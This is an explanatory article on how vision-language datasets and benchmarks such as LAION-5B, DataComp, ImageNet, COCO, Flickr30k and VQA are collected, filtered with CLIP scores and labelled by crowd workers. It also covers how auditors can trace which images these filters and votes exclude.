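# How vision-language datasets and benchmarks are built, and how to audit what their filters leave out

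## What vision-language benchmarks and their training data are made of

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that relates images to text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, defines it as a function from a visual input and a textual input to an output, which may be a sentence, a class label or a score. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about a picture, and search a collection for pictures that fit a description. Most current systems combine a visual encoder, which turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), with a language model and a mechanism for feeding it those vectors.

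Developers train a vision-language model on data that now usually consists of hundreds of millions or billions of image-text pairs, each an image with its accompanying text. They then test the model on a test set, a separate collection of images for which people have supplied the right answers. A benchmark is one or more test sets with a fixed scoring method.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) released *LAION-5B*, a set of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the web, as training data. COCO and ImageNet serve as tests. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built *DataComp* as a benchmark for filtering methods. They keep the model and training code fixed, ask participants to choose the training pairs, and judge each choice by training a model on it and running that model on 38 test sets, including ImageNet and COCO.

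| Collection | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (2012–14 challenge version) | 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images in 1,000 categories | Test set |
| COCO (2014 release) | 82,783 training, 40,504 validation and 40,775 test images | Test set |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion image-text pairs | Training data |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion image-text pairs | The pool from which DataComp participants select |
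| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion image-text pairs from CommonPool | Training data |

The ImageNet counts come from Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, and the COCO counts come from *Microsoft COCO* (2014). Both collections include a training portion, which researchers trained models on directly for years. Now that models learn mainly from the web, people use the collections as test sets, though some developers still use the training portions to build filters.

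### Labelled by people or harvested from the web

There are two ways to build collections like these. In the first, people decide what belongs. The makers of ImageNet fixed a list of categories, searched for candidate images and paid online workers to confirm each one. This gives reliable labels, but paying for every image limits the size of the collection. Schuhmann and colleagues count 330,000 English pairs in COCO and 2.3 billion in the English subset of their own dataset.

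The second way uses software instead of workers. Schuhmann and colleagues started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted every image that came with alt-text, the description a page attaches to an image for screen readers and search engines. They downloaded the images, discarded very short texts and very small files, and then used an existing model to discard pairs whose text did not seem to match the image. That last step reduced about 50 billion images to just under 6 billion. The candidate pool is what remains after crawling, downloading and basic cleaning. The filtered set, on which the model trains, contains only the pairs that also pass the quality filter.

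Some filter of this kind is hard to avoid, because people don't write alt-text to train models. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Of the images that did, 10.9% had uninformative text such as "blank". Some site owners also write alt-text to improve their search rankings. A person therefore still decides what belongs in a harvested collection, but does so by setting a rule once for billions of image-text pairs that nobody will look at.

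Many models are trained on data selected by a small number of such rules. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluates 194 public models, and the same few families of training data recur: OpenAI's private 400 million pairs, Google's WebLI with 10 billion pairs in 109 languages, the CommonPool and DataComp sets, and several other web-crawl selections.

### How CLIP compares an image with a text

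Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP as their filter. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) developed CLIP at OpenAI and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training makes the vectors for an image and its own text point in nearly the same direction.

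Each training batch contains N image-text pairs. Comparing every image in the batch with every text gives N × N combinations, of which only N are real pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N real pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved more than a billion comparisons. No one labels the data, and the only supervision comes from which text accompanied which image on the web.

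The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image vector x and a text vector y,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value runs from −1 to 1. The CLIP score of an image-text pair is this cosine, computed with CLIP's two encoders.

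Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with (3, 4) for a photograph of a dog and (4, 3) for the alt-text "a dog on a lawn". The numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the score is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the alt-text were instead a camera's file name with the vector (4, −3), the numerator would be 12 − 12 = 0, so the score would be 0. A vector's length doesn't affect the score. Replacing (4, 3) with (8, 6), which points the same way, gives 48 / (5 × 10) = 0.96 again. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, and real scores are far lower than 0.96. CLIP filtering keeps only the pairs whose score exceeds a chosen threshold, which was 0.28 for LAION's English pairs.

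The same machinery can classify images into categories for which it has had no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The model encodes the image and a sentence for each category, made from a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and chooses the sentence with the highest cosine with the image. To get probabilities, it divides each cosine by a constant called the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides by the total over all categories. In the toy example, if "A photo of a dog." has the vector (4, 3) and "A photo of a cat." has the vector (0, 2), their cosines with the photograph are 0.96 and 0.80. With a temperature of 0.07, the value at which CLIP's training began, the model gives "dog" a probability of about 91%.

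Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet in this way, matching a well-known earlier network trained on the 1.28 million labelled images in ImageNet's training set. The result depends somewhat on the wording. The template alone added 1.3 percentage points over bare category names, partly because a bare name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one "crane" category for the machine and another for the bird).

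CLIP can recognise a thing correctly as a classifier and still discard pictures of it as a filter, because the two tasks use the cosine similarity differently. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so it is correct if the right label scores 0.20 and every other label scores 0.10. A filter compares the score of every image-text pair with the same fixed threshold, and a pair scoring 0.20 would have failed LAION's.

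The typical vision-language model is no longer a pair of encoders like CLIP. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the move to designs that pass the output of a ready-made vision encoder to a large language model. That encoder is often a CLIP-type model, so choices about its web image-text pairs still affect the newer systems. Curation also matters for the newer systems' own training data. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) changes only the data, keeping architecture, training recipe and compute fixed, and reports better quality for the cost at several model sizes.

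### The loop between test set and filter

Developers usually choose among possible filters by trying them. They train a model on the data each filter keeps, then select the filter whose model scores best on the test sets. They then report that model's quality on the same test sets. This process favors filters that keep data useful for those tests, and the final score doesn't measure what is lost outside them.

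DataComp used a benchmark's own images to select training data. For one filter, Gadre and colleagues sorted the pool's images into 100,000 clusters, found the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training image, and kept only pairs from those clusters. They combined this filter with CLIP filtering to produce DataComp-1B. At the largest scale, adding the ImageNet step to CLIP filtering raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 79.2%. The average over all 38 tests rose by less, from 65.0% to 66.3%, but the increase shows that the step did not just improve ImageNet accuracy while lowering accuracy on the other tests.

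In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained the filter itself on the training portions of ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k, another captioned test collection. In their comparison at DataComp's second-largest scale, ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.8%, while the average across 38 tests rose from 55.0% to 56.0%.

CLIP is an earlier example of this loop. Radford and colleagues gathered its training data with 500,000 search queries, and they made sure that the list included every entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, so whatever their reason, the researchers used the names of those categories as search terms to collect data for a model that they would then test on ImageNet. They acknowledge the general problem, saying that they repeatedly checked performance on validation sets during development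 and describing their main collection of 27 tests as "undeniably co-adapted with the development and capabilities of CLIP".

The test set influences the training data through the choice of filtering rule, so deleting every copy of a test image does not remove that influence. This differs from ordinary leakage, where copies of test images slip into the training data. Developers guard against such copies. Gadre and colleagues removed near-duplicates of test images from their pool, and Radford and colleagues found that overlap rarely shifted CLIP's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

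There is a reasonable case for judging filters by ImageNet accuracy, since developers need some measure and Gadre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the average over all 38 of their tests. But those tests don't cover everything a developer might care about. They also found that the correlation with individual tests varies widely and is sometimes negative.

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) show that popular tests can miss what a model loses when it is trained only on English captions. They trained some models only on images with English captions, and others on images from the whole world with the captions machine-translated into English. The English-only models scored higher on ImageNet (70.4% to 68.2%) and on COCO, where they found the right caption for an image 59.3% of the time against 54.0%. They scored lower on a set of landmarks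 from 84 countries (43.8% to 49.5%) and slightly lower on Dollar Street, a collection of household objects photographed in homes across 63 countries (48.5% to 50.0%). A developer who ran only ImageNet and COCO would keep the English filter, and Pouget and colleagues think it unsurprising that most of the field did, given how prominent those tests are.

Software agents can now run the whole data-selection loop. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) let coding agents propose a selection rule, train a model on the result, read the scores and revise the rule, typically for ten rounds. On DataComp's smallest scale, an agent clearly beat the strongest standard CLIP filter. The main measure is the best score of the session, and the agent sees its benchmark scores after every round, so it can tune the selection to the tests more closely than a human team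 would.

### Three ways for content to be missing

When a model fails on some kind of image, a developer may suspect that the training data lacked such images. Three situations fit that suspicion, and they have different remedies.

Content may be missing from a dataset because it was never on the crawled web, or wasn't there in a form that yields an image-text pair. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, assembled 100 billion pairs without any quality or language filter. English made up 35% of them, Telugu 0.036% and Maori 0.001%. At that rate, a random sample the size of CLIP's training set would hold about 4,000 Maori pairs. Images without alt-text are also lost at this stage, as are images whose links have died. For example, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*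 (2026) could retrieve only 11.49 million of the 12.8 million images in DataComp's smallest pool. Changing a filter's threshold won't recover any of this content, so someone has to collect it.

Content can also be missing because a filter removed it from the candidate pool, in which case a different rule could have kept it. The pass rate measures the share of a group's image-text pairs that survive filtering. Hong and colleagues found that some groups already rare in CommonPool also had lower pass rates, a pattern they call exclusion amplification.

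Training data may also contain useful content whose benefit the chosen benchmarks don't measure. When Wang and colleagues increased their training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs, their largest model's error on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%, but its error in identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. A developer who looked only at ImageNet might well discard the additional 90 billion pairs as nearly worthless.

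It can be hard to tell from outside why a dataset lacks a certain kind of image. CLIP reads handwritten digits with only 88% accuracy on a standard test, worse than a very simple method, and Radford and colleagues traced this to a training set with almost no similar images. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the web had few such images or the 500,000 queries missed them, because the company released neither the data nor what it left out. LAION's release has a similar gap because its pipeline saved only the pairs above the threshold. Gadre and colleagues published an index of CommonPool with a CLIP score for every pair, so anyone can compare the data before and after filtering.

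## Reconstructing a dataset's history from its records

To tell whether a filter removed some kind of image or the crawl never found it, an auditor has to know what each stage of a dataset's construction did. For a large web dataset, this information is usually spread across a paper and its supplement, data files, some code and a few blog posts, which don't always agree.

### Tracing a dataset stage by stage

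The first step is to identify the exact version, because datasets with similar names can follow different rules. People use "LAION" for LAION-400M, LAION-5B and a corrected version of LAION-5B. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes the first of these, which has 413 million English pairs. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with a different threshold, and its corrected version appeared in 2024.

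For every stage from crawl to release, the auditor then writes down the rule, its source document, and how well the record supports it. A rule is stated if the curators wrote it down for this version, and inferred if the auditor has to work it out from the data, the code or a related dataset. Otherwise it is unknown. The table does this for LAION-5B, using the paper and datasheet by Schuhmann and colleagues and the March 2022 announcement by Romain Beaumont, one of those colleagues.

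| Stage | Rule | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Take images with alt-text from Common Crawl | Paper | Stated |
| Minimum size | Drop alt-text under 5 characters and image files under 5 KB | Paper, announcement | Stated |
| Maximum size | Drop images of very high resolution | Announcement | Rule stated, cut-off unknown |
| Duplicates | Drop repeated web addresses | Announcement | Stated |
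| Filter model | Use the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP for English and a multilingual CLIP for the rest | Paper | Stated, with a reason |
| Threshold | 0.28 for English, 0.26 for the rest | Paper, datasheet, announcement | Values stated, reason for leaving 0.3 unknown |
| Illegal content | Find it with CLIP vectors and drop it | Paper, announcement | Stated in outline, details inferred from LAION-400M |
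| Rejected pairs | Do not save them | Datasheet | Contents unknown |

The curators chose this filter model because OpenAI had not yet released its larger CLIP models when the work began, and they later kept it for consistency.

The entry on illegal content is an example of an inference. Schuhmann describes how the software for LAION-400M compared each image with category words such as "selfie" and "porn", then dropped possibly pornographic images whose text or content also suggested children. He reports that this removed many harmless images. LAION-5B probably used a similar procedure, but its documents don't repeat the steps, so an auditor should record them as inferred rather than stated.

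### What each kind of record can prove

A paper is good evidence of the rules its authors meant to apply, but it often gives their reasons only briefly. Supplements tend to give more detail. DataComp, for example, removed near-copies of test images from its pool when a similarity score exceeded 0.604169, and its supplement shows how that threshold was chosen, so readers can judge the choice for themselves. In a test on a collection of altered copies, nine in ten of the images the detector flagged at this threshold were real copies, and it caught eight in ten of the copies in the collection. CLIP, at the same precision, caught 2%.

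Supplements often include a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, what it contains and how people should use it. LAION-5B and DataComp answer the same 59 questions, so their disclosures are easy to compare. One question is whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether it is representative, for example in geographic coverage. LAION-5B gives only the totals before and after filtering. DataComp gives a count for every step: about 88 billion candidates found, 40 billion downloads attempted, 16.8 billion completed, 13.1 billion left after removing unsafe content and copies of test images, and 12.8 billion drawn at random from those. Neither answer addresses geography.

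Curators fill in their own datasheets, and some contain mistakes. Schuhmann and colleagues answer the question about preprocessing by saying they did none, then mention in the next sentence that they removed images for safety. Gadre and colleagues write that they respect robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not access. Common Crawl, which supplied their links, does respect it. But *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites a developer of the download tool, who says that it follows only instructions attached to individual images, not the current site-wide files. This matters to anyone who downloads the images now, because many sites have tightened their robots.txt files since 2023.

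Some curators now add a machine-readable description to their datasets. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) released machine-written captions for about 490 million images. Each dataset has a record in Croissant, a common format for dataset metadata, and the curators also publish the instructions they gave the captioning model. A shared format makes entries easier to find and compare, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

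The released metadata columns are evidence about the data itself. For each pair in LAION-5B, they give the image's web address, width and height, the text, the CLIP score, and estimated probabilities that the image has a watermark or is unsafe. An auditor can check that the threshold was 0.28 by finding the lowest CLIP score in the English files. The columns can also expose errors in the documents. According to the datasheet, every pair comes with its caption's language, but Beaumont writes in the announcement that only the multilingual part has that column.

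Researchers can do an entire audit with these files without downloading any images. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 100,000 rows from each of the 160 files that make up LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They ran a hate-speech classifier on the text column and found that the rate of text flagged as hateful was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset.

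Columns contain errors too. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that the most frequent "web address" in LAION-2B-en is "UNLIKELY", which occurs 33,142 times, probably because of a parsing error. In LAION-400M, "UNLIKELY" is one of three values in the column that flags sexual content, so some values likely ended up in the wrong column.

A dataset's columns include only what its curators chose to publish. For CommonPool, Gadre and colleagues scored pairs for sexual content, toxic text and similarity to test images, and used the scores to discard some of them. They released neither the scores nor the discarded pairs, so people outside the team can repeat a CLIP filter on CommonPool but can't measure what the safety filter removed.

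An auditor can read the code to learn details that the written description leaves vague, such as the order of steps or what happens when a download times out. Schuhmann and colleagues link to the program that turned Common Crawl into LAION-5B. Because programs are often edited later, the auditor needs the version from the months when the curators ran it. For LAION-5B, those months were September 2021 to January 2022. Having that version still doesn't prove which settings the curators used.

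Blog posts, talks and videos are weaker evidence for numbers, but they are often the only place where curators give their reasons. They reflect what one person remembered or wanted to stress, and they can change. For example, Schuhmann's August 2021 post contains an update from that December. It's sensible to save a dated copy of a post and to note the timestamp of a claim in a video.

### Why LAION's threshold moved from 0.3 to 0.28

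For LAION-400M, Schuhmann and his collaborators tried several thresholds and had people judge how well the texts matched the images. He writes that 0.28 and 0.29 "also seemed okay in many cases", but that they chose 0.3 to be conservative. LAION-5B came out seven months later with a threshold of 0.28 for English.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, noticed the change and wrote that the reasoning behind it "is not clear". They suggest the curators may have wanted to get the dataset past five billion pairs, and recommend that curators justify and document such choices.

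Further down in the LAION-5B announcement, Beaumont writes that the curators selected the thresholds "based on human inspection of the test results". That is the only line in the record about the method. Beaumont doesn't say who inspected what, give any results, or explain why a value the curators had passed over the year before was now the better one.

Other people's data can at least show how much the change matters. Gadre and colleagues tried both thresholds on a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, keeping only English text. The 0.3 threshold kept 94.3 million pairs and the 0.28 threshold kept 130 million, which is 38% more. The models they trained on the two sets scored almost the same. Both reached 55.3% on ImageNet, and their averages over 38 tests were 50.2% and 50.1%.

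These numbers also allow a rough check of the five-billion theory. If LAION's crawl had the same proportions, a threshold of 0.3 would have kept about 1.7 billion of its 2.32 billion English pairs, and the whole dataset would have had about 5.2 billion pairs, which is still over five billion. The two pools differ, so this is only an estimate, and it doesn't cover the 0.26 threshold for other languages, which had no predecessor in LAION-400M. But the estimate makes it seem less likely that LAION lowered the English threshold to reach five billion.

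The change affects comparisons between the two datasets. Birhane and colleagues found that, for the largest model design they tested, models trained on LAION-2B-en labelled photographs of Black and Latino men as criminals more often than models trained on LAION-400M. They attribute this to the size of the dataset, but the threshold also differed. To separate the two effects, a researcher can delete every pair that scores below 0.3 from LAION-2B-en and train again. Researchers can't test a threshold below 0.28 because the curators didn't save the rejected pairs.

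### Training sets that outsiders cannot inspect

Published records can't fill every gap in a dataset's history. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, and outsiders have little more than a short description of the search queries used to collect it. MetaCLIP, a later project, had to start from that description when it tried to rebuild the data. Schuhmann and colleagues point out that most of the groups that followed OpenAI released neither their data nor their models. Google has not released WebLI or the datasets behind ALIGN and BASIC, two of its earlier models. In their 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues write that outsiders cannot independently evaluate such datasets, although companies sell products built on them.

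This affects open datasets as well. The pairs that CLIP filtering kept in LAION-5B and DataComp-1B depend partly on the data OpenAI collected to train CLIP. Researchers can learn how the filter behaves by running images through CLIP and seeing which kinds get low scores. But they can't tell from the scores whether the cause is a shortage of similar images in OpenAI's data, poor captions, or the way the model learned. The evidence table lists the filter model's training data as a separate stage, marked "unknown" for both datasets.

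Published audits concentrate on LAION and CommonPool because those datasets are public, so they also have the longest lists of known faults. The lack of a similar list for the closed WebLI dataset is not evidence that WebLI is better.

### Why a dataset of links keeps changing

LAION-5B and CommonPool are tables of web addresses and texts, not images, so everyone who wants the images has to download them again from the original sites. Two reasons for this are size and copyright. LAION made a 10-terabyte copy of the LAION-400M images for internal use, but Schuhmann explains that licensing prevented its release. Schuhmann and colleagues also see a benefit for privacy, because if someone persuades a website to delete a picture, later users of the dataset can't download it from there.

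Two teams who download the "same" dataset in different years get different images, because links die and pictures change. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the LAION-5B links it tried were dead. The study examined ways to tell whether a given picture was among the training images of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION data. For the same reasons, the researchers could not guarantee that every image they treated as training data had been used to train the model.

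Losses for CommonPool are larger. Every image had downloaded successfully between December 2022 and March 2023. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images in the smallest pool and 98.3 million of the 128 million in the next were still reachable, a loss of about 23% in each. Oh and colleagues had tried 371.8 million DataComp links by April 3, 2026, and 76.1% worked.

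A download can fail even when the image still exists. In the crawl by Oh and colleagues, the server refused access for 6.5% of links and reported the page missing for 6.4%, and the domain name didn't work for 2.9%. A refusal may only mean that the site now blocks automated downloads. Download settings can also exclude images that still exist. Only 39.6% of the links gave the researchers a usable image, mostly because they rejected any image under 256 pixels on its shorter side.

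Published scores are therefore safer than a fresh download for auditing a filter. Gadre and colleagues computed CommonPool's CLIP scores while the images were still online, so link decay doesn't affect a pass rate based on those scores. An auditor who needs the images themselves, for instance to run a new classifier, should first measure the share of each group's links that still work. Otherwise a group whose websites have closed could look like one that the filter removed.

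A link can also keep working but lead to a different picture. A site's owner may replace an image for ordinary reasons, or someone may replace it to plant harmful training data. Gadre and colleagues therefore published a SHA-256 hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Downloaders can discard images whose fingerprints no longer match, although this can't bring back the originals. LAION-5B's columns contain no image fingerprint, so its users can't make this check.

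The more thorough remedy is to store the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this for images that are free of copyright. When an image must be removed, the curators replace it with one of about 25 million others that matches it in content, appearance, size and other features. This keeps the dataset's size and general character stable, but an auditor still needs to know which images were replaced and when.

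## How annotators choose and label the images in test sets

An auditor can trace a test set stage by stage, just like a training set. Its builders list categories, search for pictures, recruit workers, write instructions for them and set a rule for combining their answers. Images can drop out at every step. Four older collections that researchers still use show how: ImageNet, COCO, Flickr30k (photographs with captions) and VQA (questions about photographs).

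### Choosing the categories

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) takes its categories from the roughly 80,000 noun concepts in WordNet, an English database. Each concept comes with a definition, so a worker can tell a river bank from a financial one. But an object that WordNet lacks can't become a category. About 20% of the categories in the 2009 version had very few images, either because the web offered few ("vespertilian bat") or because a photograph can't easily show the concept ("two-year-old horse").

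The challenge version that most people mean by "ImageNet" has 1,000 of the full collection's 21,841 categories. Russakovsky and colleagues drew the first list at random, then removed by hand any category that seemed too obscure. In 2011 they changed 321 categories, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", because nobody could draw a clear box around the object. The next year, to test fine distinctions, they replaced 90 more with dog breeds, which now make up 120 of the 1,000. These decisions suited a contest, and they still determine what a model's ImageNet score measures.

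According to *Microsoft COCO*, the team looked for everyday objects by combining frequent English words with the categories of an earlier test set, and by asking several children aged four to eight to name every object they could see. This gave 272 candidates. The team then rated each candidate from 1 to 5 for how common and useful it was, and removed those for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find. That left 91 categories. The 2014 release has 80 of them, and the 11 held back include "shoe" (too many examples), "door" (too ambiguous) and "hair brush" (too few examples). Requiring many examples makes sense for training a detector, but it also removes any object that is common in one part of the world and rare in the photographs the team could search.

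Flickr30k and VQA have no category list. Their makers took photographs of everyday scenes and let workers decide what to mention or ask about.

### Finding the images

Deng and colleagues sent each category's synonyms to several search engines. Their project poster, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team added longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The translations found pictures that an English search would miss, but a photograph described only in Hindi or Swahili still had little chance of being found.

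COCO's images all come from Flickr. To find cluttered scenes rather than neat pictures of one centered object, COCO used searches that paired two objects, such as "dog + car", or an object with a type of scene. It included at most five pictures taken by the same photographer within a short period, and paid workers removed the neat pictures that the searches still returned. The object-pair searches favor objects that people photograph alongside others on COCO's list of categories.

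*From image descriptions to visual denotations* (Young, Lai and colleagues, 2014) presents Flickr30k, a set of 31,783 Flickr photographs of everyday activities and events, including 8,092 from an earlier set. Almost all of the newly added photographs have a Creative Commons license, which lets others reuse them, so photographers' choice of license affected which ones were included. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) reused 204,721 images from COCO and added 50,000 clip-art scenes, so any kind of photograph missing from COCO is also missing from VQA.

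All four collections depend at least partly on Flickr. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) relabels people in Open Images, another large collection of Flickr photographs, and acknowledges that Flickr's geography and English category lists give such datasets a cultural bias. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found ImageNet, Open Images and COCO over-represent North America and Europe.

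### What workers see and what they are told

The makers of ImageNet, COCO and VQA hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. ImageNet's workers saw candidate images with a category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that they saw no alternative labels. A worker who sees a malamute under the heading "Siberian husky" may well mark it, without knowing that malamutes have their own category.

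Caption writers have more freedom, so their instructions matter more. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected five captions per image. They told workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, to leave out unimportant details, and not to give people proper names. Each worker had to judge what was important. If one worker in five would mention a certain object, the chance that none of the five captions mentions it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For 5,000 of the test images, Chen and colleagues collected 40 captions each, which reduces that chance to about 0.01%.

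Young and colleagues chose caption writers who didn't know the people or places in the pictures. They wanted general descriptions such as "Three people setting up a tent", not what the photographer might write, such as "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula". This makes captions more comparable, but the name of a festival, dish or building appears only if the caption writer recognizes it.

For VQA, Agrawal and colleagues asked workers to write questions about a picture that an imaginary "smart robot" probably couldn't answer but that "any human can easily answer" while looking at it. In pilot tests, this had produced more interesting questions than asking workers to outwit a toddler or an alien. A question about a local custom doesn't meet the "any human" requirement, because most people elsewhere couldn't answer it.

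### How separate judgments become one label

| Test set | Image source | Workers | Judgments | Acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Several search engines | Mechanical Turk | At least 10 per image on a sample from each category, then as many as the category needs | The estimated chance that the image is correct passes a threshold |
| COCO object labels | Flickr | Mechanical Turk | 8 per image | One vote is enough, and later stages remove errors |
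| COCO captions | COCO | Mechanical Turk | 5 captions per image, 40 for some | No vote, all captions serve as references |
| Flickr30k | Flickr | Crowd workers | 5 captions per image | No vote, but the makers remove ungrammatical or non-descriptive sentences |
| VQA | COCO and clip art | Mechanical Turk | 3 questions per image, 10 answers per question | Full marks for any answer that at least 3 workers gave |

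ImageNet collected more votes per image for harder categories. Deng and colleagues used votes on a sample of images to estimate how likely an image was to belong to a category after any combination of yes and no votes. Two yes votes and one no meant a probability of 0.85 for "cat", but only 0.68 for "Burmese cat". They then collected votes on each remaining image until the estimate was high enough.

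A majority rule works well when workers make occasional, independent mistakes, but badly when most of them lack the same piece of knowledge. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, found an example when they compared English, Dutch and German captions of the same Flickr30k photographs. One photograph shows the back of a street organ, a large mechanical instrument on wheels, in a Dutch shopping street. All five Dutch workers and two German workers identified it. The English captions describe it as "a yellow truck", "a strange looking wood trailer" and "an unusual looking vehicle".

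Suppose three workers label that photograph, and only one has seen a street organ before. If the task is to name the object, their answers might be "street organ", "truck" and "truck", making the majority label "truck". A model that correctly answers "street organ" will then lose a point. If the task is to confirm that the picture shows a street organ, as in ImageNet, the votes are yes, no and no, and the image is left out of the test set.

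Hiring more workers of the same kind makes this worse. Let p be the share of the worker pool that recognizes the object, and assume that everyone else votes no. The chance that at least two of three workers vote yes is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 1/3, this is 7/27, or about 26%. The probability falls to 21% with a majority of five workers and 14% with a majority of nine. If two-thirds of the pool recognizes the object, a majority of three accepts the image 74% of the time. For regional objects, then, the makeup of the worker pool can affect acceptance more than the number of votes per image.

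COCO's rule for object labels works much better in this case, because a category counts as present if any of eight workers marks it. With p = 1/3, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or 96%. The COCO team chose the rule to avoid missing objects, and calculated that eight workers who each had a 50% chance of marking an object would all miss it only 0.4% of the time. But one careless worker can add a wrong label, so the team needed later stages to catch errors. And if only one worker in ten recognizes an object, all eight miss it 43% of the time.

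VQA gives partial credit for answers that only one or two workers gave. A model's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of the ten workers who gave exactly that answer. For example, if the question is "What is parked in the street?" and seven workers write "truck", two write "street organ" and one writes "barrel organ", a model scores 100% for "truck", 67% for "street organ" and 33% for "barrel organ". Either name for the organ would have scored 100% if all three workers who recognized it had used that name.

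Majority voting is still common, and it often overrules people. Basu and colleagues asked three workers whether each of several thousand web images showed a named object, such as a house or a flag, and took the majority answer. Any two workers agreed 83.6% of the time. When three people answer yes or no, either all three pairs agree or only one does, so this figure implies that about 75% of the votes were unanimous and the other 25% split two to one. Many of the dissenters were probably wrong, but the final labels don't show which ones knew something the others didn't.

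### What happens to disputed items

Checking a finished test set can show how many of the accepted images are correct, but not how many correct images the vote rejected. Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people check accepted images from 80 categories at each level of the hierarchy, and 99.7% were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later found five errors among 1,500 images from the challenge's test set, so the share of correct images was also 99.7%.

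Figures in the original paper give a very rough estimate of how large that second group could be. Deng and colleagues collected over 10,000 candidates per category on average, and they cite an estimate that about 10% of image search results are accurate. That would be about 1,000 correct candidates per category, but the 2009 version has just over 600 images per category. An average category could therefore have lost a few hundred correct images, though the gap may only mean that search results get worse further down the list, or that the team had not yet put every candidate to a vote.

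Russakovsky and colleagues also used some rejected images to build a training set for object detection, in which a model has to find every object in a picture. Workers had voted down about 24% of the set's images for some category, and these served as examples of pictures without that object. If workers wrongly rejected an unfamiliar variety of an object, a model trained on these images would learn not to recognize that variety as the object.

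Later teams have tried to correct the labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) used several models to propose new labels for the 50,000 validation images. It kept the original label wherever every model agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to check. Five workers judged each set of up to eight proposed labels, answering yes or no only if they were at least 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. Unlike the original procedure, this one lets an image have several correct labels and lets workers express doubt. It can't bring back images that the original workers rejected. It also can't catch an error that all the models share with the original label, because people never check those images.

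Whole categories can also be in dispute. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reviews the categories for people in the full ImageNet and lists 1,593 of them as offensive. Workers also rated categories from 1 to 5 for how easily a picture can show them, since a photograph can show that someone is playing a violin but not that someone is a debtor. Each rated category's score was the average of several ratings. Removing content improves the dataset in this case, and others can check the decisions against the published lists.

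### Stereotypes in the Flickr30k captions

Captions can also include information that the picture doesn't show. Researchers had assumed that Flickr30k's captions describe only what is visible, because the writers knew nothing else about the pictures. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, tested this assumption by looking through images and captions in a purpose-built viewer.

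One photograph shows a young woman and a bald man with crossed arms looking at each other indoors. Only one of its five captions sticks to what is visible. Another has a worker "being scolded by her boss", and a third describes a manager talking to an employee about job performance. Nothing in the picture shows who manages whom, but several writers assumed that the man is in charge. Because they made the same guess, comparing their captions wouldn't expose it.

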